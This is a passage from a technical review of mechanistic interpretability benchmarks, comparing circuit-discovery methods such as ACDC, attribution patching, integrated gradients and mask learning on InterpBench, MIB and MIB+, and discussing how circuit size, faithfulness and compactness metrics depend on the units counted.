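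ACDC beat subnetwork probing, a form of mask learning, when subnetwork probing used one mask per node (p ≈ 0.0004). ACDC did not differ significantly from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, although 16 models are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in these networks were tiny, possibly because training had continued until every patch on the validation set gave the right result. Tiny gradients would fully explain the poor performance only if they were small in some places and not in others, because dividing every score by the same number would leave the ranking unchanged.

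A newer experiment suggests that the poor result may not reflect a general weakness. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran the methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. Plain edge attribution patching had a median AUROC of 0.960, close to ACDC (0.979) and integrated gradients (0.975). Tan and colleagues tested a different set of models and used other models to decide whether to rank edges by signed or absolute scores, and either change could have improved the result.

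Tan and colleagues wanted known circuits as training data for a neural network that predicts the circuits of models it has not seen. InterpBench contained many duplicate circuits. Of the 84 program-based models they considered, one was defective and 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others. To get more variety, they applied strict training to 30 more programs, but only eight produced usable models. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's outputs. Building a network around a chosen circuit is evidently still difficult, even for very small programs.

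#### What a high AUROC can hide

A circuit usually contains a small share of a model's edges, so a method can have a high AUROC even when its top-ranked edges are all wrong. Suppose a model has 262 edges and 15 of them form the circuit. If a method ranks 15 wrong edges first, then the 15 right ones, then everything else, each right edge still outranks 232 of the 247 wrong ones. The AUROC is 0.94, but a researcher who kept the top 15 edges would have none of the circuit's edges.

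Real methods do better than that, but the problem still appears in their results. When Tan and colleagues limited each method to the number of edges in the true circuit, ACDC found a median of 56% of the true edges, and both versions of edge attribution patching found between 58% and 59%. A researcher who wants to read the circuit should check these figures as well as the AUROC.

### MIB's scores on a known circuit

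Mueller and colleagues included one model of this kind in MIB. They trained it themselves, following the InterpBench method, to do the indirect object task with a simplified circuit. It has six layers with four heads each. These are the edge AUROC scores:

| Method | Replacement value | Edge AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Edge integrated gradients, activation path | Counterfactual | 0.81 |
| Edge attribution patching | Mean | 0.78 |
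| Edge attribution patching | Optimal | 0.77 |
| Edge mask learning | Counterfactual | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | Counterfactual | 0.73 |
| Edge integrated gradients, input path | Counterfactual | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes (compares vectors, no ablation) | None | 0.71 |
| Node integrated gradients | Counterfactual | 0.62 |
| Random scores | None | 0.44 |
| Node attribution patching | Counterfactual | 0.30 |
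| Exact edge patching | Counterfactual | 0.28 |

The differences near the top probably mean little. All the scores come from a single model, and random scores, which should give about 0.5, gave 0.44.

The strangest result is that exact edge patching scored 0.28, while attribution patching, which only approximates it, scored 0.73. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are ablated. But too few examples would add noise, which should move the score towards 0.5, not below it. Attribution patching also treats edges one at a time, yet it scored much higher. A score of 0.28 means that exact patching mostly ranked the true edges below the others, so reversing its ranking would give 0.72. The error therefore seems systematic. One possible cause is ranking by signed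 scores, if ablating the true edges tends to give scores with the opposite sign. Without an explanation, the 0.28 is not a good reason to distrust exact patching.

The 0.30 for node attribution patching is hard to interpret for a different reason. Mueller and colleagues scored each coordinate of a component's output separately, while the answer key lists edges between whole components. A coordinate's score measures how much it matters, but not which later component reads it. If a head has ten outgoing edges and only one is in the circuit, scores for the head or its coordinates can't identify which one. The 0.30 therefore reflects both the quality of the scores and the mismatch between the scored units and the answer key.

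### What the answer key covers

InterpBench's labels identify which heads and whole MLP blocks belong to a circuit and how they connect, but they don't cover the neurons inside a block or the directions in the residual stream. The labels are even coarser in Gupta and colleagues' indirect object model, because each node of the circuit corresponds to an entire layer.

Good scores on InterpBench are evidence about how well a method finds attention heads and MLP blocks, but not direct evidence about how well it finds neurons or directions. Training only required the whole output of an MLP block in the circuit to behave correctly under patching, so any number of the block's neurons might produce that behavior. A method could rank those neurons at random and get the same score, as long as it ranked the block correctly.

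Gupta and colleagues name training at the level of subspaces as future work, which would allow tests of distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders. The losses would hardly need to change. One would assign each variable in the program to a set of directions instead of a head, and apply the strict loss to the remaining directions. A neuron version would assign variables to neurons. But a network trained this way would have clean neurons or directions because the training put them there, so it could show whether a method finds such units when they exist, but not whether ordinary models have them.

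The models would also need to perform more tasks. Each InterpBench model performs only one and has few features, so it has little need to store them in superposition. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders for this reason and suggest training models that contain many circuits. They also cite a 2024 proposal by Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso for polysemantic benchmark models with known circuits. In the enlarged benchmark from August 2026, Tan and colleagues kept heads and MLP blocks as the nodes, so the labels are no finer than before. They left graphs of single neurons to future work, partly because such a graph can have billions of edges even for a fairly small language model.

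### The right circuit depends on the replacement value

Even for heads and MLP blocks, there may be no single correct circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with the compiled model that computes the proportion of "x" characters. The head in its second layer reads from the first MLP block and directly from the input embedding, but it uses only each token's position from the embedding.

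Whether the edge from the embedding to the head counts as part of the circuit depends on the type of ablation. The edge carries position information, which is the same for every input, so replacing its value with its value on another input changes nothing, and the edge looks irrelevant. Replacing the value with zero destroys the position information and breaks the model. An earlier evaluation counted the edge as part of the true circuit but tested three methods that all relied on values from other inputs, and none of them recovered the circuit completely. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit to exclude edges that matter only under zero ablation, and all three methods then recovered it perfectly.

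They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, so zero ablation is the right choice only if working out the positions counts as part of the task. The choice of ablation also matters in ordinary models. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small could recover less than 0% or more than 100% of the logit difference, depending on how they ablated the rest of the model.

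InterpBench's strict loss adopts one answer to this question. It lets parts outside the circuit contribute a constant, but requires that they not vary in ways that affect the output. In the 3x + 2 example, B could be 2 for every input and supply the constant term. Patching B from another input would then have no effect, while setting it to zero would make every output wrong by 2.

Gupta and colleagues' own tests suggest that this happens. In one model, half of the parts outside the circuit changed at least 75% of the outputs when set to zero, though none had any measurable effect when patched from another input. In a second model, by contrast, one part of the labelled circuit had no effect when patched from another input but changed about 35% of the outputs when set to zero. Gupta and colleagues say the zero-ablation results may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, but note that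 many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

Miller and colleagues' objection is manageable because InterpBench's labels are mostly sound for methods that use counterfactual values. Mean-ablating single parts outside the circuits also has almost no effect. A method that relies on zero ablation needs different labels.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that benchmarks such as Tracr and InterpBench assume a behaviour has one correct circuit, and that this assumption doesn't hold for language models.

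Their main evidence comes from the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They trained masks on the model's edges to find a circuit that still works when every other edge carries zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both got every example right, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. They also found pairs with little overlap on eight other tasks.

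Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that if each edge adds roughly its own contribution to the output, some very different sets of edges must add up to nearly the same total, because a large model has so many possible sets. These sets all give the right answer as long as it scores clearly higher than the alternatives.

Although the percentages are small, the circuits overlap more than random sets of edges would. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges in this description, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, half the number observed. In 20 searches without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every circuit. These were only 0.3% of all the edges found, but 20 random sets as large as these circuits would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. With the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, and a circuit of only those 11 got over 90% of the examples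 right.

Chen and colleagues reduced these to three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This circuit was right 86.7% of the time, but it may use a shortcut quite unlike the full model's method. With no input to its queries and keys, the head attends equally to all positions. Wang and colleagues had classed it as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit for "John" more, which favors the right answer, "Mary".

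Chen and colleagues deny that even these three edges are essential. When they prohibited all three, the search could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy for the whole task, but it succeeded after they split the sentences by the order of the names. But the split makes the task much easier. If the repeated name always comes second in the opening clause, as in "Mary and John … John", the answer is always the first name, so a circuit can answer correctly without detecting any repetition.

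Stricter tests also leave fewer circuits to choose from, though still more than one. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct name was more probable than the other name. Using a different mask-learning method, they compared this kind of goal with matching the full model's probabilities for every word. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their edges under the first goal and 34% under the second. The replacement value mattered as well. They ran ACDC several times, testing the heads within each layer in different orders. With counterfactual values, 29% of all the edges found appeared in every run, compared with 4% with zeros.

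Building a model around a known circuit only partly answers this objection. The interchange loss trains the output to follow the labelled circuit whenever a patch makes that circuit disagree with the rest of the network, so it would penalise a second circuit that pulled the output back to the original answer. There is therefore a good case that the labelled circuit determines the output of an InterpBench model.

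A known circuit may not be the only set of edges that can reproduce the behaviour. Tan and colleagues compared their trained predictor with node-level subnetwork probing. The predictor's circuits matched the known circuits better, with an average precision of 0.49 against 0.35. But the circuits from subnetwork probing behaved more like the full model, with a distance from perfect faithfulness of 0.14 against 0.18 (0 is best). Judging the two methods by faithfulness alone would therefore favour subnetwork probing, even though its circuits were further from the known ones.

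The interchange loss that provides this guarantee also trains a network not to restore the original answer when heads fail, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small. InterpBench scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles backup heads, even though the benchmark's labels cover heads better than other units.

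## Comparing circuits built from different units

When there is no known circuit to compare with, as in an ordinary trained model, researchers judge a circuit by its size and its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour it preserves. Faithfulness has the same scale for every kind of unit, but size has no common scale. In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 20 attention heads has a tenth as many units as a circuit of 200 MLP neurons, but it has about 3.9 million weights, compared with about 307,000 for the neurons.

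### The weighted edge count

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues convert every circuit to edges. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including some of a node's coordinates counts as including that fraction of each edge:

|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

The sum runs over the edges (u, v) in the circuit. N_u is the set of coordinates in u's output, and N_C is the set of coordinates in the circuit. Dividing by the number of edges in the model gives the size as a percentage.

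Suppose a component has 50 outgoing edges. The whole component then counts as 50 edges, 77 of its 768 coordinates count as 50 × 77/768, or about 5, and a single edge counts as 1.

The same rule can be used to compare the 20 heads with the 200 neurons. If each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and a head has about 206 outgoing edges on average. Twenty average heads account for about 4,100 edges, or 13% of the model. An average MLP block has about as many outgoing edges as a head, but 3,072 neurons share them, so 200 average neurons account for only about 13 edges, or 0.04%. The circuit of heads is therefore about 300 times larger than the circuit of neurons when measured by edges, but only 13 times larger when measured by weights.

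The number of outgoing edges a head has also depends on its layer. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409, while a head in the last layer has two, one to the last MLP block and one to the output. The three name movers in the Mary and John circuit together have less than half as many outgoing edges as one first-layer head. A circuit of late heads can therefore look small just because few components come after them.

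### CPR and CMD

Any single circuit size is an arbitrary choice, so Mueller and colleagues test each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. At each size they measure the faithfulness f, using counterfactual ablation. Two scores then summarise the curve:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here k is the circuit size, from 0 to 1. CPR is the integrated circuit performance ratio, for which higher is better, and CMD is the integrated circuit-model distance, for which 0 is best.

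CPR and CMD disagree when faithfulness exceeds 1, which can happen when a circuit leaves out the negative name movers. A faithfulness of 1.4 improves CPR but worsens CMD, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help the model do the task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what hurts its performance.

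If faithfulness jumped from 0 to 1 at a certain circuit size, CMD would equal that size, so a CMD of 0.28 is roughly what a method would get if its circuits started to work at 28% of the model. For comparison, the faithfulness of random circuits stays near 0 up to half of the edges and must reach 1 when the circuit is the whole model. If it rose linearly between those two points, CMD would be 0.75 and CPR would be 0.25. The random circuits in MIB had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75.

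### The 2025 results by unit

These are CMD scores for two kinds of unit and two scoring methods. IG stands for integrated gradients along the input path.

| Task and model | Node patching | Node IG | Edge patching | Edge IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Indirect objects, Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
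| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Science questions (easy), Llama 3.1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

"Patching" here means attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching. Edges do better than nodes in every row. On the indirect-object task in Llama 3.1, the CMD was 0.28 for nodes and 0.01 for edges.

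Mueller and colleagues think the nodes did poorly because including a node means including many edges, so a node circuit can't be as sparse as an edge circuit. Edges have a built-in advantage over whole nodes, because any circuit of whole nodes is also an edge circuit of the same size. The best edge circuit of a given size therefore can't be worse than the best node circuit of that size. For example, if a head has 50 outgoing edges and only two matter for the task, an edge circuit can include just those two, while a node circuit that includes the head has to include all 50.

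As in the InterpBench test, the nodes in these tests were single output coordinates rather than whole heads. This makes node circuits smaller but may not help much. If a signal is spread evenly over 768 coordinates, keeping 77 of them preserves about a tenth of it. The 0.28 is therefore evidence about output coordinates and only weak evidence about MLP neurons.

Some of the gap comes from the attribution scores rather than from how circuit size is measured. Changing from attribution patching to integrated gradients lowered the node result in Llama from 0.28 to 0.17, with the same units and size measure. On the science questions, the node circuits did hardly better than random circuits, which scored 0.74. This is hard to explain only by how much each node adds to the measured size, since even circuits with half of the model apparently failed to match its behaviour.

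The ranking of the units can also change with the metric. Arad and colleagues list CPR scores for the same methods on MIB's private test set. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, node integrated gradients scored 1.87 and the edge version 1.05, although the edge version had the better CMD. On indirect object identification in the same model, the edge version did much better on both metrics (CPR 2.08 against 0.42).

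A method's CPR and CMD may describe different circuits. If both are computed on the same circuits, CMD can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1. But edge attribution patching has a CPR of 0.85 and a CMD of 0.01 on the indirect-object task in Llama, so the two scores must come from different sets of circuits. Edges were probably ranked by signed scores for one set and by absolute scores for the other.

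### Pruning at several levels at once

Counting one circuit in several ways shows the effect of counting more directly. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) trained about 55,000 masks on GPT-2 small in a single run, one for every attention block, MLP block, head, MLP neuron and output coordinate. They took the replacement values from counterfactual inputs. If the training removes a block, it also removes everything inside that block.

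They compared the result with three methods that prune edges. Edge pruning trains a mask for each edge, and DiscoGP trains masks for edges and single weights. These are the percentages of each unit that the methods removed for the indirect object task:

| Method | Heads | MLP blocks | MLP neurons | Edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks at several levels | 76.4 | 50.0 | 73.6 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
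| Edge pruning | 43.1 | 0 | 0 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| Edge attribution patching | 19.4 | 0 | 0 | 96.7 | 0 |
| DiscoGP | 59.0 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 93.1 |

The new method removed the most heads, blocks and neurons but the fewest edges, so which method found the smallest circuit depends on the unit counted. On a task about which of two years is greater, however, it removed the most of every unit, including edges (99.2%).

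Both conversions put methods designed for a different unit at a disadvantage. For the edge methods, Haider and colleagues count a node as removed only if it has no connections left. If even one edge from an MLP block survives, all 3,072 of its neurons count as kept, so the zeros in the neuron column mostly reflect the counting rule. To count edges in their own circuit, they assume that all its nodes are connected to each other, which makes the count as high as possible.

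Haider and colleagues then pruned edges inside their finished circuit. For indirect objects, the share of edges removed rose from 93.4% to 97.1%, and accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.1%. These runs started from a slightly different circuit. So more than half of the edges counted as part of the node circuit were not needed. On a pronoun task, the same step raised the share from 95.2% to 98.8% and improved accuracy. This suggests that much of the difference between node and edge circuits in MIB could come from how edges are counted, though they did not run their method on MIB.

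The table also shows that a circuit's small size means little if the circuit isn't faithful to the full model. Edge attribution patching removed more edges than edge pruning, but its circuit got every example wrong. DiscoGP removed even more edges, and its circuit usually got the right name. However, it used zero ablation, and its predictions over the whole vocabulary were far from the full model's, with a KL divergence of 6.7, compared with 0.17 for edge pruning and 0.47 for the new method.

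### The BlackboxNLP entries and the leaderboard

All three teams in the circuit track of the BlackboxNLP 2025 competition worked with edges or paths, so the competition improved methods for finding edges but did not compare units.

Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. One version averaged the scores from edge attribution patching and the two kinds of integrated gradients. Another started edge pruning from the integrated-gradients scores. Averaging all four sets of scores worked best, with a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients alone and 2.30 for exact edge patching.

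A second team, Nikankin and colleagues, kept the scores from integrated gradients but changed how they chose edges. An edge can help on some examples and hurt on others, so they resampled the training data many times and removed the edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and searched for the best circuit with integer programming instead of adding edges greedily. Their CMDs were among the lowest, for example 0.01 for indirect objects in Qwen 2.5. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, their CMD was 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 of plain edge attribution patching.

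The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from the input to the output. This worked well on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small (a CMD of 0.02) but poorly in Qwen 2.5 (0.57). Arad and colleagues concluded that no method was best overall. They did not compare running times, and most entries covered only some of the models.

Arora and colleagues report that the edge version of Matryoshka Attribution, which led MIB's leaderboard in September 2026, had an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is a CPR, so on average these circuits favour the right answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full model does. If the same circuits were scored by CMD, they would get at least 4.6, much worse than random circuits. The result shows that the method is very good at finding edges that promote the right answer, but it is not evidence that the circuits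 imitate the model.

### Compactness

Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR on two grounds. The first is that logit differences have no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can make up for failure at others. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 up to 10% of the model, 3 at 20% and 50%, and 1 at full size. The method's CPR is 2.05, while a method with perfect faithfulness at every size has a CPR of 1.

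The second problem is that large circuits dominate the score. The ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but CPR measures the area on a linear one. Circuits containing 50% to 100% of the model account for half of the area, and those below 2% account for less than a fiftieth. Most people who look for circuits want small ones, but a method could fail at all the small sizes with almost no effect on its CPR. CMD has the same problem because it also uses a linear scale.

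Their alternative, compactness, replaces faithfulness with the share of examples on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the counterfactual answer. They call this share IIA, for interchange intervention accuracy, and average it over the logarithm of circuit size:

compactness = Σ (log kᵢ₊₁ − log kᵢ) · ½(IIA(kᵢ) + IIA(kᵢ₊₁)) / (log kₙ − log k₁)

The score lies between 0 and 1. If the circuits in the example above always ranked the wrong answer higher up to 10% and always ranked the right one higher from 20%, their compactness would be 0.28, and the perfect method would score 1.

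The choice of metric affects how well a method appears to perform. Arora and colleagues found that older mask-learning methods trained for a single circuit size got high CPRs but were less compact than plain attribution patching. Penalizing size more strongly raised their compactness but lowered their CPR.

Compactness ignores the size of the logit difference, so a circuit with three times the model's logit difference scores as well as one that matches it. It also misses effects too small to change which answer has the higher logit. More importantly for comparing units, Arora and colleagues measure circuit size as a share of all units of the type they are testing. One percent of the heads and one percent of the neurons are very different amounts of the model, so a compactness of 0.8 for heads can't be compared directly with 0.8 for neurons.

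### Running the circuit that was counted

Researchers can also count a circuit in one unit and then test it in another. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, distinguish two ways to test an edge circuit. In an edge-level test, only the chosen edges carry their original values. In a source-level test, every node with at least one chosen edge keeps all its outgoing edges. If a component has 50 outgoing edges and the circuit includes one, the source-level test keeps all 50, but the researcher reports a size of 1. MIB's weighted count avoids this mismatch because a node that keeps all its edges counts as that many edges.

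Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and the model has to repeat the target. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five word sets in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

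Some edges appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. Depending on the model, this shared core had an accuracy between 0.12 and 0.62 when tested at the edge level, and between 0.51 and 0.99 when tested at the source level. The gain was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, where accuracy rose from very low to almost perfect.

The 0.85 figure is for a core that leaves out much of each circuit. The complete circuits in that model had an edge-level accuracy of 0.88, so a source-level test could have raised accuracy by at most 0.12. The problem is therefore greatest for incomplete circuits, which are the ones a test should detect.

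The experiment is also a reason not to compare circuits by their overlap. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges found for one frequency band appeared in all three runs for that band, but each circuit did about as well on the other runs' data as on its own. Edges that appeared for only one band helped the other bands nearly as much as their own. Two runs with the same unit can give very different circuits for the same behaviour, so a difference between a head circuit and a neuron circuit doesn't show that they describe different mechanisms.

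Comparing circuits of equal size can also be misleading. Integrated gradients did very well on MIB, but in the largest Pythia model it reached an accuracy of only 0.02 with as many edges as ACDC, which reached 0.88. With five times as many edges, integrated gradients reached 0.60. A comparison of units at a single size could easily show a similar difference that is caused by the method rather than the unit.

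### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can be small and faithful but still reveal little about a task. Li and Subramani tested two further properties, consistency and specificity, and found that both depend heavily on the unit. A circuit is consistent if the same units matter on different examples of the task, and specific if those units matter more for this task than for others.

They used six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of the examples. Consistency, which they call reuse, is the average share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared the accuracy lost by zero-ablating the task's own circuit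 with the average accuracy lost by ablating the circuits for the other five tasks.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific, and neuron circuits were the reverse. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were similar to neuron circuits. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons, and they were only slightly more consistent.

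Circuits built from the larger units may lack specificity for a simple reason. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 23 units. With integrated gradients, at least 93% of the units in the Gemma circuits were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks out of 26 share at least 20, so the circuits for different tasks could hardly differ. Ablating 23 blocks also removes 88% of the model's neurons, whereas ablating 10% of the neurons removes 10%, so it is not surprising that the first harms every task. Using the same 10% cutoff for both kinds of unit therefore compares a drastic intervention with a much milder one.

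This doesn't explain everything, because MLP blocks were less dominant in the other models. In Llama 3.2 3B, they made up at most 41% of a circuit. Of the 17 units that appeared in that model's circuits for all six tasks, 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which attended mostly to the start of the text. Li and Subramani also ablated the units that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. This usually hurt other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where ablating these units removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

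The low consistency of neurons is also open to interpretation. Ten percent of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000, and 3.9% of that is still more than 900 neurons that recur across examples. About 200 nodes were enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that many of the 24,000 may be noise. But Li and Subramani also tried keeping only the top 1%, and neurons were still much less consistent than the larger units. There is a separate reason to be cautious about the neuron circuit for indirect objects, because ablating it left accuracy on that task unchanged.

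The scoring method mattered at least as much as the task. For heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that integrated gradients and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 (shared units divided by all units in either circuit), while two circuits that integrated gradients found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A comparison of heads scored by one method with neurons scored by another is therefore likely to reflect the difference between the methods rather than the difference between the units.

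### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Deciding whether heads or neurons better explain the Mary and John task requires testing both circuits with the same sentence pairs, metric, replacement values and treatment of token positions, and with the same components left working outside the circuit. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found did the task with every MLP block working, while the 200 neuron nodes for agreement did theirs with every head working, so neither count includes the other kind of unit.

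Ablating everything outside the circuit would treat both kinds of circuit alike, but a circuit made only of neurons would then fail because nothing would move information between tokens. The comparison therefore has to be between circuits that contain both attention and MLP components. For instance, one could fix a set of heads and compare whole MLP blocks with selected neurons inside them. One could also fix the MLPs and compare whole heads with directions inside those heads.

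The researcher should rank both kinds of unit with the same scoring method, tuning its settings separately for each kind. When running a circuit, the researcher should include exactly the units or edges counted in its size. Each circuit also needs its own random control of the same size.

Researchers should compare circuit sizes at equal faithfulness, or faithfulness at equal size, preferably at several points, since a single point may favor one unit by chance. No measure of size is neutral, so it is worth reporting at least two, such as weighted edges and the number of weights. If the circuits rank differently on these measures, as they did for Haider and colleagues, the data don't show which circuit is smaller.

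## Whether a method tested on heads can be trusted on neurons

Benchmarks with known circuits label only heads and whole MLP blocks, so a high score on them doesn't guarantee that a method also ranks neurons well. Researchers can test this by running the same methods on several kinds of unit and checking whether the same ones perform best on each.

### MIB+ scores by unit

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues made such a comparison on MIB+, their extension of MIB. Eight of its tasks, all in Llama 3.1 8B, cover every kind of unit. Four are the subject-verb agreement tasks from the neuron experiments, and the other four are arithmetic with plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

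The table gives averages over these eight tasks. The first number in each cell is the CPR, which is higher when circuits strongly favour the right answer. The second is compactness, which is higher when small circuits still rank the right answer above the wrong one. Random rankings have a CPR of 0.2 to 0.3 and a compactness close to 0. Binary masking and node pruning are forms of mask learning that train for one circuit size.

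| Method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons | Neurons and heads | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka Attribution | 1.45 / 0.51 | 6.22 / 0.56 | 6.25 / 0.55 | 5.83 / 0.47 |
| The same, with more small budgets | 1.38 / 0.51 | 3.90 / 0.62 | 4.41 / 0.62 | 3.73 / 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.14 / 0.50 | 1.47 / 0.60 | 1.30 / 0.60 | 1.20 / 0.57 |
| AttnLRP | 1.09 / 0.44 | 1.63 / 0.54 | 1.65 / 0.55 | not tested |
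| Node pruning | 1.09 / 0.38 | 2.85 / 0.19 | 2.82 / 0.20 | 1.74 / 0.20 |
| Binary masking | 1.04 / 0.44 | 4.76 / 0.25 | 4.62 / 0.26 | 2.12 / 0.31 |
| Attribution patching | 0.66 / 0.24 | 1.49 / 0.48 | 1.33 / 0.46 | 1.13 / 0.45 |

Only the ranking of methods within each column can be compared across units, and it changes a lot. By CPR, integrated gradients ranks second to Matryoshka Attribution on heads and MLP blocks but last on neurons, almost level with attribution patching. Binary masking moves from second-last to second on neurons.

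The order by compactness changes differently. Both older mask methods beat attribution patching on heads and blocks but fall far behind it on neurons. If we count Matryoshka Attribution once, the rank correlation between the first two columns is about 0.26 for CPR and 0.77 for compactness. Six methods are too few for a precise figure, and several differences in the first column are tiny. Still, among these methods, CPR on heads and blocks was a poor guide to CPR on neurons, except that Matryoshka Attribution led on both.

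Attribution patching worked much better on neurons than on heads and MLP blocks in all four arithmetic tasks. With heads and MLP blocks as the units, it did no better than a random ranking, with a CPR of 0.14 and a compactness of 0.02. On neurons, its CPR was between 1.00 and 1.60 and its compactness between 0.27 and 0.38. A likely reason is that attribution patching relies on a linear estimate, which is less accurate for larger changes, and replacing a whole MLP block is a much larger change than replacing one neuron.

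The tests on heads and neurons differ in more than the unit. Arora and colleagues scored neurons and SAE features separately at each token position, but heads and blocks only once per prompt. They also ran more passes through the model for the finer units, about 5,000 instead of 2,000. When they tested neurons alone, they left every attention head intact. This last difference probably has little effect on how the methods rank, since the results for neurons and heads together are close to those for neurons alone.

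#### Neurons that earlier work had found

The arithmetic tasks allow a more direct check, because Feucht and colleagues had already used causal interventions to identify neurons in layer 18 that help compute the answers. Matryoshka Attribution ranked these neurons at least as highly as integrated gradients did with an optimiser setting chosen for neurons, but it recovered them no better than chance with the standard setting.

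The older mask methods also recovered the listed layer 18 neurons no better than chance, even though binary masking had the second-highest CPR on neurons. A method can evidently find neurons that raise the logit difference when everything else is ablated, yet miss neurons that matter in the intact model. The list is incomplete, so a method could miss the neurons on it and still find other important ones. But CPR alone would not have shown that these methods missed the listed neurons.

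The setting is the small constant in the optimiser Adam. On addition, Arora and colleagues trained the neuron version four times longer with the standard constant, and its circuits were still less compact than those from the simpler methods. Too little training was therefore not the only problem. Anyone who tunes a trained method for a new unit needs a measure other than CPR to tell whether the tuning worked.

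### Disagreement over MLPs

Arora and colleagues also compared how different methods rank the components on the original MIB tasks. The weaker gradient methods gave rankings broadly similar to Matryoshka Attribution's for attention heads but clearly different for MLP blocks. The stronger methods, including exact patching and AttnLRP, gave rankings closer to Matryoshka Attribution's for both.

This is a good reason not to treat methods' agreement on heads as evidence that they agree on MLPs. A study that tested methods only on heads could conclude that the choice of method hardly matters, which would be false once MLP blocks were included.

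Misranking a few MLP blocks can also make a circuit fail. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads but only 32 MLP blocks. If a method ranks one essential block near the bottom, every circuit too small to include that block will fail, even if the method ranks the heads well. This may have happened with attribution patching on arithmetic.

However, the analysis covers whole MLP blocks, so it doesn't show that the methods disagree about single neurons. The arithmetic results suggest that a linear estimate may even work better for neurons.

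The methods sometimes disagree about heads too. Matryoshka Attribution, AttnLRP and the mask methods gave a high rank to head 9.6, a name mover in GPT-2 small, but integrated gradients and exact patching ranked it among the lowest. The backup heads could explain the low rank from exact patching, but less obviously the one from integrated gradients, which changes all the heads together.

### RelP on neurons and on larger components

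RelP looked better than integrated gradients on neurons but worse on heads and MLP blocks, which is another reason not to assume that a method's ranking on one unit holds on another. In the agreement experiments, RelP found smaller neuron circuits than integrated gradients did. Arora and colleagues also scored it on heads and MLP blocks in MIB. Over 12 combinations of task and model, its mean CPR on the validation data was 0.72, compared with 1.30 for integrated gradients with ten steps and 0.46 for attribution patching. Its compactness was 0.26, compared with 0.47 for integrated gradients and 0.15 for attribution patching.

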